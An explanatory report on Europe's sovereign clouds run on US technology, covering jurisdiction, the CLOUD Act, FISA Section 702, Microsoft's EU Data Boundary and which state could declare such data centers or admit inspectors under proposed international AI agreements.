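# European sovereign clouds built on US technology, and which state could open them to AI inspectors

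## What a sovereign cloud separates, and what opening one to inspectors would require

Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage and software over a network from a provider that keeps the machines in data centers. A sovereign cloud is a cloud service designed to stop a foreign state from readily obtaining the data in it or shutting it down. Several of Europe's sovereign clouds are hybrids, in which local companies, local staff or both run technology from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

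European governments want such clouds because three non-European companies hold more than 70% of the European market (Agence Europe, *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*). They fear that the US government could order those companies to hand over data, under laws such as the CLOUD Act of 2018, or to cut off service (the "kill switch"). Journal du Net's *Comparatif : que valent les clouds dits souverains des hyperscalers ?* (2026) dates the surge of interest to Donald Trump's return to power and cites an estimate that 83% of Europe's spending on business software and cloud services goes to US firms.

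Data centers can also house AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models. Researchers have proposed international agreements under which states would declare such data centers and let inspectors visit them. Sovereign clouds complicate these proposals. If a French company runs Google's software on American chips in France, for example, it is not obvious which state could truthfully declare what the data center holds, or which could let inspectors in.

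### The layers of one data center

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. It is a useful example because AWS has published who holds most of the parts, in its *Frequently Asked Questions* and launch statement (AWS, 2026). The right-hand column below is an inference from the general rules of jurisdiction, which the next part explains.

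| Layer | Who holds it in Brandenburg | States with a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Land and building | The site stands on German soil | Germany |
| Legal owner of the infrastructure | A German company under a German parent, which Amazon owns | Germany; the United States through Amazon |
| Operator and staff | A sister company, also German, whose operating staff live in the EU | Germany; for some staff, another state of nationality |
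| Encryption keys | AWS or the customer, as the customer chooses | Germany; the customer's state |
| Cloud software and updates | Amazon | The United States |
| AI chips | The German owner holds the hardware; US firms dominate chip design | Germany; the United States through export rules |
| Customers | Anyone who opens an account | The customer's state |

A fourth German company holds the trust certificates, the digital credentials that other computers use to verify the service's identity. EU customers sign their contracts with another Amazon company, in Luxembourg.

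The layers matter to an AI inspector because the company at each one knows different things. The owner should know how many AI chips it bought and where it put them. The operator can see which customer rented which machines and for how long, since the Brandenburg cloud keeps its billing and usage metering in the EU. Neither necessarily knows what the customer computed. AWS states that the system underneath its rented machines gives its own operators no technical means of reading a customer's work. The security firm NCC Group supported this claim after reviewing the system's design, though AWS commissioned the review. AWS also states that most of its services accept encryption keys (the secret codes that make scrambled data readable) which AWS cannot obtain. These protections would hinder a German official or any other inspector too.

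Amazon writes the cloud's software. AWS says that authorised EU-resident staff can access a replica of the source code in exceptional cases, so that they can keep the service running if Europe loses contact with the rest of the world. Having this emergency access does not by itself enable them to vouch for what the code does.

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* scores a cloud service on eight objectives, including ownership and strategy, exposure to foreign law, data, operations, supply chain and technology. Each objective gets a level from SEAL-0 (no sovereignty) to SEAL-4 (full EU control with no critical foreign dependency), and the service's overall level is the lowest it gets on any objective. In a tender for the EU's own institutions, three groups with their own technology reached SEAL-3. A fourth, which uses the French company S3NS and its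 Google technology, reached SEAL-2 even though only EU companies operate the service, according to the European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026). The European Commission concedes that SEAL-4 is not realistic at present because Europe depends on others for chips and hardware.

The scale measures freedom from foreign control, not openness to inspection. A cloud could reach SEAL-4 even if its own government could not see what ran in it.

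### Who may make rules, and who may walk in

International law gives states two main grounds for claiming jurisdiction. *Jurisdiction of States* (Oxman, 2007) sets out the territorial principle, under which a state has jurisdiction in principle over all persons, property and activities in its territory. Under the nationality principle, a state has jurisdiction over its nationals, including companies, wherever they are. Germany can therefore regulate the Brandenburg site because it is in Germany, and the United States can at the same time regulate Amazon because it is an American company.

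States use different tests to decide a company's nationality. Many common law countries look to the place of incorporation and many civil law countries to the company's seat, while for some purposes states also look to where the controlling owners are. The International Court of Justice held that Belgium had no standing to bring a claim for the Belgian shareholders of a company incorporated in Canada, although they held most of the shares. That ruling concerned diplomatic protection, the right of a state to take up its nationals' grievances against another state, so it does not stop a government from giving orders to a parent company at home. AWS's German companies are German by both incorporation and seat, and the United States' claim on them is through their owner.

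The kind of jurisdiction also matters a great deal here. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) distinguishes three kinds, taken from the American Law Institute's 2018 restatement of US foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply that law, chiefly through courts, and jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel compliance.

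The rules on making law for people abroad are fairly permissive. The restatement requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it wants to regulate. Ryngaert regrets that its drafters did not define the phrase further, and asks whether clearing a payment in dollars through a US bank would be enough. The wording also leaves open whether a supply of American software would be enough, if that were a French cloud operator's only tie to the US.

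According to Oxman, however, a state may not send its agents into another state's territory to restrain a person or property, or to perform any governmental act, without that state's consent. The US government may order Amazon, in the United States, to produce records about the Brandenburg site, but it would need Germany's consent to send officials there to count the servers. Likewise, German officials could enter the site under German law but would need US consent to collect the design documents from Amazon's American offices.

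International inspectors, too, would need the consent of the state where they operate (the host state). Even UN peacekeepers deploy with that consent, and it would be odd if AI inspectors needed less. The host state can consent in advance by joining a treaty, but a contract between a US technology company and its European partner cannot substitute for the state's consent.

A host state's consent lets inspectors into the country and perhaps into the data center, but it does not give the state control of everything inside. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about data centers in general. It treats operators as "jurisdictional hooks" through which their home state can reach facilities abroad, and estimates that US companies operate 48% of the non-US projects in its dataset by investment value. But it distinguishes claiming jurisdiction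 from having actual control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states.

Two states' good claims can also conflict, as when one state forbids what the other requires. Some lawyers argue that the territorial state should then come first. European governments have taken that side before. Oxman recounts their protests when the United States tried to control the foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies to enforce its export restrictions. Some states passed blocking statutes, which forbid their nationals to help enforce foreign laws. Today, AWS's German companies are subsidiaries of an American company, and the French operator of Microsoft's technology is a licensee. If the United States and the host state both joined an AI agreement, its shared rules could remove much of the conflict, but only on the matters it covered.

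The term "host state" needs qualifying in Europe because EU members have transferred part of their law-making to the Union. The Union is not a state, but it follows the same principles of jurisdiction as states when it regulates outsiders. A treaty might bind Germany, the Union or both, but the inspections would take place in Germany in any case.

### Four degrees of separation

The main European arrangements differ in how far they separate the operator, the company whose staff run the service day to day, from the US technology supplier.

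The smallest change is data residency alone, where the US company makes a promise about where data stays but still runs everything. An example is Microsoft's EU Data Boundary, which Microsoft (2025) announced as complete in February of that year. Microsoft's *Continuing data transfers that apply to all EU Data Boundary Services* acknowledges that personnel outside the boundary will sometimes have remote access to data inside it, and Microsoft's *Change log* records further kinds of outward transfer in January and April 2026.

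AWS went further and put its cloud into separate subsidiaries with European managers and EU-resident staff, but Amazon still owns them. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) consider this narrower protection against foreign jurisdiction than a cloud owned by a local partner would provide.

S3NS has such a partner. The French defence and technology group Thales holds the majority, Google is the minority shareholder, and the service uses Google's cloud technology. Bleu is a joint venture of the French companies Orange and Capgemini. It uses Microsoft's technology under licence, but Microsoft owns no part of it.

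Meinhardt and colleagues say that partner-operated clouds aim at "severing jurisdictional hooks", and that this effectively blocks requests under foreign laws such as the CLOUD Act. That may be too strong, because the law of genuine connection is unsettled. They conclude more cautiously overall that these offerings often rearrange dependence on US companies without ending it. They also describe another type of cloud, which is disconnected from the supplier's global network and sometimes from the internet. Its users are mostly defence and security bodies, and many of the installations are secret, so they cannot be compared using public documents.

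The main distinction in the European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is roughly the same. The act would sort public-sector cloud services into four assurance levels. According to *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (Ruohonen, Stark and colleagues, 2026), the lower two concern where the provider stores and processes data, and the upper two concern who governs and administers the service. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said that US law makes it hard for American companies to reach the third level, according to Agence Europe.

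The four degrees differ in how far they separate a cloud from American ownership and staff. At every degree the cloud still runs on American software, and Bleu depends on Microsoft's code as much as the EU Data Boundary does.

### Declarations, inspections and four tests

A declaration is a state's formal statement to its treaty partners of the facilities, equipment or activities that an agreement covers. An inspection is a visit by agreed inspectors to check a declaration or look for something a state left out. Both are part of verification, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines as giving one party greater confidence that another is keeping the rules.

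Proposed AI agreements would send inspectors to data centers because the most advanced models need enormous computing power, and the machines that supply it are in buildings that inspectors can visit. Scher and Thiergart add that such visits can often substitute for technical checks that do not exist yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would even allow challenge inspections modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, in which one party can demand a visit to a site it suspects. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would limit inspections to the largest clusters, and perhaps to randomly chosen chips or racks, to protect companies' trade secrets.

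No published source applies such schemes to Europe's sovereign clouds, so any answer must come from the law and how the clouds work. Four tests make the cases comparable, and each can be applied to both the host state and the United States.

1. Does the state know, or can it find out, what is in the facility? A count of chips is the easy part. Finding out what the chips are doing may take usage records, the customer's help and sometimes the customer's keys. The state would also want some assurance against concealment: *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking a data center's design for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do at nuclear sites.

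2. Can it compel the operator? This takes a law that covers the order and someone within reach who must obey it. Germany has the managers and staff of AWS's German companies. The United States has their owner, and in Bleu's case it has only a supplier.

3. Can it admit inspectors in practice? The host state's consent is necessary, but inspectors also need an escort, access to the right halls and someone who will bring the right records up on a screen. AWS lets only EU-resident staff control access to the Brandenburg data centers. That would not prevent an escorted visit by a foreign inspector, but it means an American government wanting to show the site to others would depend on people in Germany.

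4. Would other states believe it? A German declaration about Brandenburg would rest in part on figures that Amazon's software produces. A rival of the United States might discount it for that reason, or might simply doubt that Germany could tell if the figures were wrong. An American declaration about Bleu would invite the opposite doubt, since the whole point of Bleu is that no American company runs it.

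## The CLOUD Act and the limits of US legal reach into European data centers

US investigators who want data from a European data center can ask the host state for help or order a company under US jurisdiction to produce it. The CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act), which Congress passed in 2018, confirms that they may give such orders in criminal cases. It ended a long dispute with Microsoft over emails stored in Ireland.

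### The emails in Ireland

In 2013 the US government served a warrant on Microsoft at its headquarters in Washington state, seeking information about an email account it believed drug traffickers were using. Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored on a server in Ireland, arguing that US law did not apply overseas (Howe, 2018, *Justices officially declare Microsoft email case moot*). A district court held the company in contempt. An appeals court reversed this in 2016, ruling that the statute behind the warrant did not apply outside the United States (Ballotpedia, *United States v. Microsoft*).

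The Washington Legal Foundation, which supported Microsoft before the Supreme Court, argued that the US should have asked the Irish government for the emails (WLF's *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018)). Asking would have given Ireland a say, which it lacked under the US government's approach because Microsoft could retrieve the emails without involving any Irish official.

Congress settled the question before the Supreme Court could rule. The president signed the CLOUD Act on 23 March 2018 (Willamette University, 2018), and the government obtained a new warrant under it. On 17 April the Court declared the original dispute moot.

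Under the Act's central rule, set out in the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, a provider must preserve or disclose customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether that data is inside or outside the United States. The US Justice Department maintains that this codified earlier practice and gave investigators no new authority. It adds that the Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires every member state to have the same power over providers in its territory. Germany and France are also members, so the principle is not unique to the United States, but the United States can apply it to an unusually large number of the world's cloud providers.

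### What an order can ask for

The CLOUD Act amended the Stored Communications Act, which covers providers of electronic communication, such as email, and providers of "remote computing", meaning storage or processing for the public. A cloud that rents AI chips to anyone who opens an account fits the second category.

A company that trains AI models for its own use in its own building is probably not a provider covered by the CLOUD Act. The University of Cologne's *Rechtsgutachten zur US-Rechtslage*, a 2025 legal opinion for the German interior ministry, explains that a firm offering computing only to its parent or subsidiary falls outside the definition of a provider. US investigators would then need an ordinary subpoena for the company's own records.

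The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* sets a different requirement for disclosing each kind of data. The examples in the right-hand column are inferences from its wording.

| Data | What investigators need | Possible examples in an AI cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of communications and stored files | Normally a search warrant from a judge | Training data, prompts, perhaps a stored model |
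| Other records about a customer | Usually a court order, based on specific facts showing relevance to a criminal investigation | Detailed logs of the machines a customer used |
| Basic subscriber details | A subpoena | Name, means of payment, type of service, times and length of sessions |

The bottom two rows would be useful to an AI inspector, since they could show who rented a large block of computing power and for how long. But everything in the table concerns customers, and the University of Cologne opinion notes that the statute does not cover a provider's other business data, which would seem to exclude its inventory of AI chips. An ordinary subpoena to the parent company might obtain the inventory, because US courts have long ordered companies to produce documents they control abroad.

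The statute also restricts the purposes for which US officials can obtain data. Its warrants and court orders serve criminal investigations, and an administrative subpoena needs another statute to authorize it. A US official who only wanted to check a treaty declaration could not use these powers unless Congress made the breach a crime or created a new subpoena power. The CLOUD Act alone is therefore too narrow to support a proposal, discussed by Richardson and colleagues, that governments use cloud operators as record-keepers and as verifiers of AI companies' commitments.

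### Whose data a company controls

Swire (2020) explains in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* that US legal reach now depends on whether the provider has possession, custody or control of the data. Before 2018, the dispute was over where the data was. The phrase "possession, custody or control" comes from the rules on producing documents in US lawsuits, and courts interpret it differently. Some ask whether the company has a legal right to obtain the data, while others ask whether it can obtain the data in practice. A company may be able to do so without any formal right, for instance because it and an affiliate routinely share files.

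On either reading, a US parent that owns its subsidiary outright usually cannot avoid an order for the subsidiary's data. According to the University of Cologne opinion, US courts treat any executive who can have the information sent as having control. A court could order the American parent to instruct its European subsidiary to hand over the data, and could punish the parent with fines or criminal sanctions if it did not comply. However, under the opinion, the parent must actually be able to bring about the disclosure. Greenberg Traurig's *Memorandum* (2024), a law firm's advice that a technology vendor has put on its website, treats a US parent as controlling its subsidiary's data in every case.

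The condition could matter to AWS, since Amazon owns its German companies but has given them European managers. If those managers refused an instruction because German law forbade it, the US court could pressure only Amazon. A supplier with no shares in the operator, such as Microsoft in Bleu, would have a legal right to the data only through a contract. A court using the practical-ability test might also ask what data the supplier could reach through its software.

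Encryption can put the contents of files beyond a provider's control. The University of Cologne opinion accepts that a provider holding only encrypted data, and no key, would probably not have to produce it in readable form. It also says that a provider that deliberately locks itself out may still face sanctions, because US procedure requires parties to keep evidence for foreseeable litigation. This warning seems to apply more strongly to a provider that discards a key than to one that never had it. Under the U.S. Code, the government can require a provider to preserve records and evidence for 90 days, renewable once for another 90, but only if they are in the provider's possession. Encrypting a customer's files does not hide the customer's bills and session times from the operator.

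### European companies with American business

The CLOUD Act applies to a provider only if a US court has jurisdiction over it, and the Justice Department says the Act did not change who is subject to that jurisdiction. European ownership therefore helps, but it is not enough to put a provider beyond US legal reach.

US courts distinguish general jurisdiction, which lets them hear any claim against a company, from specific jurisdiction, which covers only claims connected with the company's dealings in the United States. According to the University of Cologne opinion, a US subsidiary is not enough to give courts general jurisdiction over its European parent, though a US branch of the parent itself might be. Specific jurisdiction requires much less contact with the United States. The Swiss legal site datenrecht describes the case of Scrutinizer, a German software company with an English-language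 website open to Americans. It had earned roughly $200,000 from about 150 US customers over several years, which a US court found sufficient for specific jurisdiction.

According to Greenberg Traurig, a European company that wants to stay beyond US legal reach should have no US parent. If it has no affiliate with a US presence, it should also avoid significant US contacts, including sales to American customers. If it has such an affiliate, the affiliate must not control the data. The law firm also advises against giving US nationals access to the data.

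Thales, Orange and Capgemini all do business in the United States, so S3NS and Bleu cannot rely on French ownership alone to keep them beyond US legal reach. But the Scrutinizer case does not show that a US court could demand a French ministry's files from Bleu. That dispute arose from Scrutinizer's American sales, whereas the ministry's files would have nothing to do with Orange's or Capgemini's American customers. A prosecutor would need a broader basis for jurisdiction over Orange or Capgemini, and would then have to show that the company controlled Bleu's data.

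### When a provider can object

The CLOUD Act lets providers challenge an order that conflicts with foreign law. A provider has 14 days to ask the court to cancel or narrow the order, and must reasonably believe that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The court may grant the request only if it finds that disclosure would actually break that law, that the customer is foreign, and that the interests of justice favor the provider.

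To decide what the interests of justice require, the judge weighs US investigative interests against those of the foreign government. The judge also considers the penalties the provider might face, the customer's and provider's ties to the United States, the importance of the data, and whether investigators could get it in a less damaging way. Ordinarily, the provider must preserve the data during the challenge but need not produce it.

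A foreign government qualifies for the procedure only if it has a CLOUD Act agreement in force with the United States and gives providers similar rights in its own law. datenrecht lists only the United Kingdom and Australia as having agreements, and describes negotiations with the EU as continuing. A provider facing a conflict with German or French law therefore cannot use the procedure. Even if the EU did qualify, the procedure covers only the contents of communications, so it would not help with a demand for usage records.

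The University of Cologne opinion concludes that German companies currently have no legal protection against these orders. datenrecht is less categorical. It notes that the Act preserved comity, the older judge-made doctrine under which US courts consider foreign states' interests, and that a provider can still invoke it. However, the court has broad discretion, so the provider cannot count on winning.

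### Intelligence collection under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) serves intelligence agencies rather than prosecutors. It lets them compel service providers to help collect the communications of non-Americans reasonably believed to be outside the United States.

Under the procedure described in the University of Cologne opinion, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence first certify categories of foreign intelligence that the agencies may collect, for up to a year at a time. A special court reviews the certification as a whole in secret. The two officials can then direct a provider to hand over data about particular users without an individual warrant. The provider may challenge the directive in the same court, but faces punishment for contempt if it loses and still refuses to comply. "Foreign intelligence" includes information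 about a foreign state that relates to the conduct of US foreign affairs, which could easily include what a European data center was doing with AI chips.

In 2022 a cloud data center, whose name is secret, successfully argued that it was not the kind of provider the law covered. Congress responded in 2024 by extending the definition to almost any service provider with access to equipment that may carry or store communications. According to the University of Cologne opinion, this may include hairdressers and dental practices. Datenrecht reports that Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, admitted the wording was poor. A later narrowing of the definition's scope is partly classified.

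The wide definition does not settle whether Section 702 reaches servers outside the United States. According to the University of Cologne opinion, that again depends on whether an American company controls them. JD Supra's *The German DSK Expert Opinion on FISA* summarizes an earlier opinion, written for Germany's data protection authorities by the US law professor Stephen Vladeck, that the section may not cover data stored exclusively by non-US persons outside the United States. On that reasoning, the AWS cloud in Brandenburg is more exposed than Bleu. US intelligence agencies could still try to reach either cloud under Executive Order 12333, a 1981 presidential order that authorizes them to collect data abroad without the operator's help, including by exploiting security weaknesses.

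Section 702 expired on the night of 12 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Fight night*, 2026). The practical effect was uncertain, and CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported a debate over what a lapse would mean. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes a push by Warner and Representative Jim Himes to renew Section 702 before newly elected members take their seats. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters hoped to renew it through the annual defense bill.

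Even if Congress revives it, intelligence of this kind would be awkward to use in a declaration, because the US government might be unable to explain to treaty partners how it learned what was in a European data center.

### How often this happens

Those who consider the danger exaggerated cite legal hurdles and the providers' own figures. The law firm CMS's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty* stresses that investigators must follow defined procedures and that customers can use technical protections. AWS says that no request has led it to give the US government content that a business or government customer stored outside the United States since it began reporting the figure in 2020. Heise's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data* cites three German lawyers who think that organizations can still use Microsoft's office software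 lawfully. They argue that the abstract possibility of US access does not make a provider unreliable without proof of systematic violations.

Heise adds that other experts disagree, and secrecy makes their doubts hard to dispel. The government does not have to tell customers when it obtains records about them or uses a warrant to obtain the contents of their files. Section 702 directives go through a closed court, and a provider cannot count what an intelligence agency takes without its knowledge. AWS's statement covers only content, not the usage records that would interest an AI inspector. The public evidence gives no reason to think that US authorities routinely take European business or government data under the CLOUD Act, but it is too thin to establish how much they obtain by all routes.

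### Europe's rules against foreign orders

Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, European authorities may recognize or enforce a foreign court judgment or administrative decision demanding personal data only "if based on an international agreement", such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, in force between the foreign country and the Union or a member state. Such treaties let one state ask another to obtain evidence for it, which is what Microsoft's supporters wanted the US to do in Ireland.

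The article allows a company to transfer data on the GDPR's other grounds, but the EU's data protection board reads those grounds narrowly. According to CMS's *EDPB rules on the CLOUD Act*, the board sees few lawful ways for a provider to comply with a CLOUD Act order, and a foreign court's decision is not enough by itself. Gerlach and Macher (2019), in *CLOUD Act’s Potential Impact on the GDPR*, call this a familiar dilemma for providers, who may violate one legal system by obeying the other.

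Much of what an AI inspector would want is not personal data. Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers "any non-personal data held in the Union" by cloud providers. On its face, that includes an operator's inventory of AI chips as well as its customers' files. Providers must take adequate technical, legal and organizational measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining this data where that would conflict with EU or national law. As in the GDPR, a foreign order has legal effect only if it rests on an international agreement.

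Where there is no agreement and obeying the order would risk a conflict with EU or national law, Article 32 says the provider may comply only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be reasoned, proportionate and specific, for example by linking it to particular suspects. A court there must also be able to review the provider's objections and take account of interests that EU law protects. A US warrant for one suspect's files might meet these conditions, but a demand for the usage records of every large AI customer in a data center almost certainly would not.

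A future AI treaty could supply the international agreement that both articles call for if the United States and either the Union or the host state were parties, and if it provided for orders of the kind in question. If it only required each host state to declare its own data centers, a US order to Amazon for the same information would still have no basis in the treaty. A treaty could also have the host state collect the records and pass them on, which would make a US order unnecessary.

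### Producing records and admitting people

Officers can send a warrant for cloud data to the provider, whose own staff find the files, instead of searching in person as they would a house. The U.S. Code expressly does not require an officer to be present. This is why the Microsoft case could begin at an office in Washington state while the server was in Ireland, and why an order to Amazon could produce records from Brandenburg without an American official leaving the United States.

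An order under the CLOUD Act compels a provider to disclose data. It does not give US officials, let alone international inspectors, a right to enter a European building. It also does not bind the host state, which is not a party to the order and has no duty to help carry it out. Germany, for example, could forbid the disclosure under its own law, and German police could stop anyone who tried to enter a data center there without permission.

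Records are also a poor substitute for a visit. They can show how many machines the operator has recorded and which customers have paid for them, but an inspector might want to know whether the operator left any out. A US court could threaten Amazon with fines until it produced a complete set of documents, but someone would still have to walk through the data center and compare the documents with the racks.

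## Microsoft: from a German data trustee to the EU Data Boundary

Microsoft has tried two ways of reassuring European customers about the reach of US law. In 2015 it gave a German company control of access to customers' data. Since 2023, under the EU Data Boundary, it has kept most of the data in Europe but run the service itself. The EU Data Boundary is the simplest case for an AI agreement because it changes where the data is but leaves Microsoft, an American company, in charge.

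### The German trustee

Microsoft announced its German cloud in November 2015 (Microsoft, 2015), while it was still fighting the US warrant for emails stored in Ireland. The news report *Microsoft agrees to store customer data in privacy-minded Germany* (2015) linked the plan to European alarm over US surveillance. Microsoft would offer its main business services from two new sites in Magdeburg and Frankfurt, with T-Systems, a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary, as "data trustee".

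Microsoft's engineers could see customers' data only with permission from the customer or from the trustee, T-Systems. If T-Systems gave permission, it also supervised the work. According to Forrester's *Microsoft and T-Systems Find Innovative Solution To Address Customer Data Privacy Concerns*, the trustee controlled both physical and remote access, under German law alone. A private network connected the two sites so that data passing between them stayed in Germany.

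*Data Trustees May Address Customers' Privacy Concerns* (Cherry, 2015) notes that Microsoft would still build, pay for and operate the data centers, while the trustee dealt with governments' requests for data. It also warns that no US or European court had tested the model. A US court applying the "possession, custody or control" test might have accepted that Microsoft had no right to the data without the trustee's permission. It might also have asked whether Microsoft, which ran the software, could get around the trustee in practice.

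The trustee, T-Systems, would have been a useful but limited partner for an AI inspector. It could have let inspectors into the data centres without asking an American parent company. But it could have told them less about the systems inside, since Microsoft chose the equipment and wrote the software.

Microsoft stopped taking new customers for the German cloud in 2018 and closed it in 2021. It said in 2018 that customers' needs had shifted and that the service's isolation limited its flexibility and its consistency with the rest of Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations* made a similar argument in June 2025, saying that special sovereign clouds often mean duplicate systems and teams, a move to a separate environment and less access to new technology such as AI. Microsoft was promoting an alternative at the time, but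 its German experience fits the description.

France's national audit court found that cloud services with the SecNumCloud qualification cost 25% to 40% more than unqualified ones from the same provider, according to a French Senate report, *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025). SecNumCloud is the French cybersecurity agency's demanding qualification for cloud services. The premium pays for strict security as well as protection from foreign law, so separation alone may cost less.

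### What the EU Data Boundary keeps in Europe

The EU Data Boundary is a set of promises about where Microsoft stores and processes data for its business services, including its Azure cloud. It has no trustee. Microsoft introduced it in three phases, each covering another kind of data.

| Phase | Data added | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Customer data: the files, text, images and software that customers put into the service | Occasional remote access by engineers; some security investigations; transfers the customer allows |
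| January 2024 | Personal data in system logs, with names replaced by artificial identifiers | Security analysis, mostly in the United States; some global quality and license checks |
| February 2025 | Data from technical support, which Microsoft promises to store in the region but not always to process there | Titles of support cases; cases passed to product engineers; customers' voicemails |

The EU Data Boundary covers the EU and the four countries of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA): Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. Microsoft's *Overview of the EU Data Boundary* lists existing or announced data centers in 15 countries, including Norway and Switzerland. An AI treaty that bound only the EU and its members would not cover some of these sites. Customers can choose the location for some services, but Microsoft assigns it for others, so a customer's data may not stay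 in one country.

The definitions leave out much of what an AI inspector would want. Microsoft's definition of "customer data" excludes the information used to configure the service, such as technical settings and the names customers give to their resources. The excluded information probably includes some records of which machines a customer set up. None of the three categories obviously includes Microsoft's own inventory of AI chips, either. Microsoft could keep both kinds of record in the United States without breaking its promise.

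The logs could be more useful. Microsoft says it replaces names in them but does not make them fully anonymous, because that would damage the record of what happened and when. An inspector might use the logs to reconstruct how a cluster was used without learning who the individual users were. However, Microsoft designed them for maintenance and security, and they may not show what a customer's AI model was doing.

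### What still leaves, and who runs the sites

Microsoft operates the service with teams from around the world, including contractors. Microsoft says most of their work needs no access to customers' data. When automated tools cannot fix a fault, however, an engineer outside Europe may connect to a European system and view data there. European privacy law treats this as a transfer even though the data stays on the European system. Microsoft requires engineers to use locked-down computers, limits their access to the task and logs it. For many services, customers can also require their approval for each access to their data. This resembles the old trustee's power, except that Microsoft runs the approval system.

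Security work sends data out of the Boundary more regularly. Microsoft's analysts look for attacks worldwide, so they gather logs with artificial identifiers, mainly in the United States, and may send them to any of the company's cloud regions. In rare cases they also transfer customers' own data. Microsoft argues that it could not otherwise spot, for example, someone logging in to one account from two distant places within minutes. Data from paid consulting work is outside the Boundary, and Microsoft stores it in the United States.

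Customers cause other transfers themselves when they email someone abroad or connect a service with different terms. These transfers matter more as customers use more AI. If customers allow models from the American company Anthropic in Microsoft's AI services, Anthropic processes their data in the United States while Microsoft continues to store it in Europe.

"Flex routing" allows Microsoft's Copilot assistant to send European customers' requests to the United States, Canada or Australia for AI processing at times of peak demand. Microsoft turned this on by default for eligible customers who joined after 25 March 2026, and TechRadar reports that it did the same for existing customers on 17 April. Administrators can turn it off. In November 2025, Microsoft had promised to keep AI processing for EU customers inside the Boundary "except as otherwise directed by the customer". Customers who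 never noticed the default have directed Microsoft only in a weak sense.

Storage and computation can thus be in different countries, and the split can change with demand. A declaration based on where customers' data is stored would be little help in determining where AI models were running. An AI agreement would need to require a count of chips and a record of work at each data center.

### The question in the French Senate

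On 10 June 2025, a French Senate commission of inquiry into public procurement heard two witnesses from Microsoft France: Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, technical director for the public sector (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025). The commission's rapporteur, Dany Wattebled, asked Carniaux about data that Microsoft received through UGAP, the purchasing body for French schools, town halls and other public institutions.

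PPC Land and Heise's *Not sovereign* both report that Carniaux said he could not guarantee, under oath, that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's explicit agreement. According to ActuIA, he explained that Microsoft must provide the data if it receives a valid US court order. He also said that no European company or public body had been affected since Microsoft began publishing reports on government requests in 2013.

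The answer attracted wide attention, but it followed directly from the CLOUD Act, under which Carniaux could not have said yes even with the data kept in France.

Another inquiry, in the National Assembly, the lower house, pursued the point on 13 May 2026. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), its rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked whether the American companies would be legally required to hand over data once a judge had rejected their objections. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, replied that the company challenges requests in court and cannot supply readable data when only the customer has the encryption key. When Chatelain and the inquiry's president pressed her, she did not answer yes or no and offered to reply in writing. Google's representative said that his company obeys judges in every country where it operates, and Chatelain concluded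 that the other companies would too.

De Bilbao also said under oath that Microsoft had never given a French public-sector customer's data to foreign authorities, and that there had been one case involving a private company in the past three years. This seems to conflict with Carniaux's statement that no European company had been affected, though the case may have come after his testimony, or the customer may not have been European. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the hearing, doubted that any company could publish exact totals when some US requests are secret. Google reports its intelligence requests only in broad ranges, and its representative said US rules prevent it from disclosing more.

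The Senate inquiry led to a bill that would have required cloud contracts to keep all public data beyond the reach of foreign law. In December 2025, a Senate committee limited the bill to sensitive data, exempted towns with fewer than 30,000 people and delayed its start until 2030. According to Richard, the committee worried about cost, small towns' ability to comply and EU rules against discriminating between suppliers. With these changes, many French public bodies could keep using clouds that Microsoft runs itself.

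### Microsoft's European promises

By November 2025 Microsoft had set up a European board of directors, made up of European nationals, which it said was "exclusively overseeing all datacenter operations in compliance with European law". Microsoft did not explain in its announcement whether the board could refuse an instruction from the parent company, or whether the parent could replace the board's members. Microsoft still owned the business, so a US court could direct an order at the parent.

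In June 2025 Microsoft made a second promise, called Data Guardian. Staff living in Europe would approve and monitor every remote connection by its engineers to European systems, and a log designed to reveal tampering would record each one. In November, when the feature was still upcoming, Microsoft described it differently, saying that an operator in the EU would be able to monitor the connections and "if necessary, halt" them. Unlike a requirement for approval, a power to halt lets a connection go ahead unless someone steps in.

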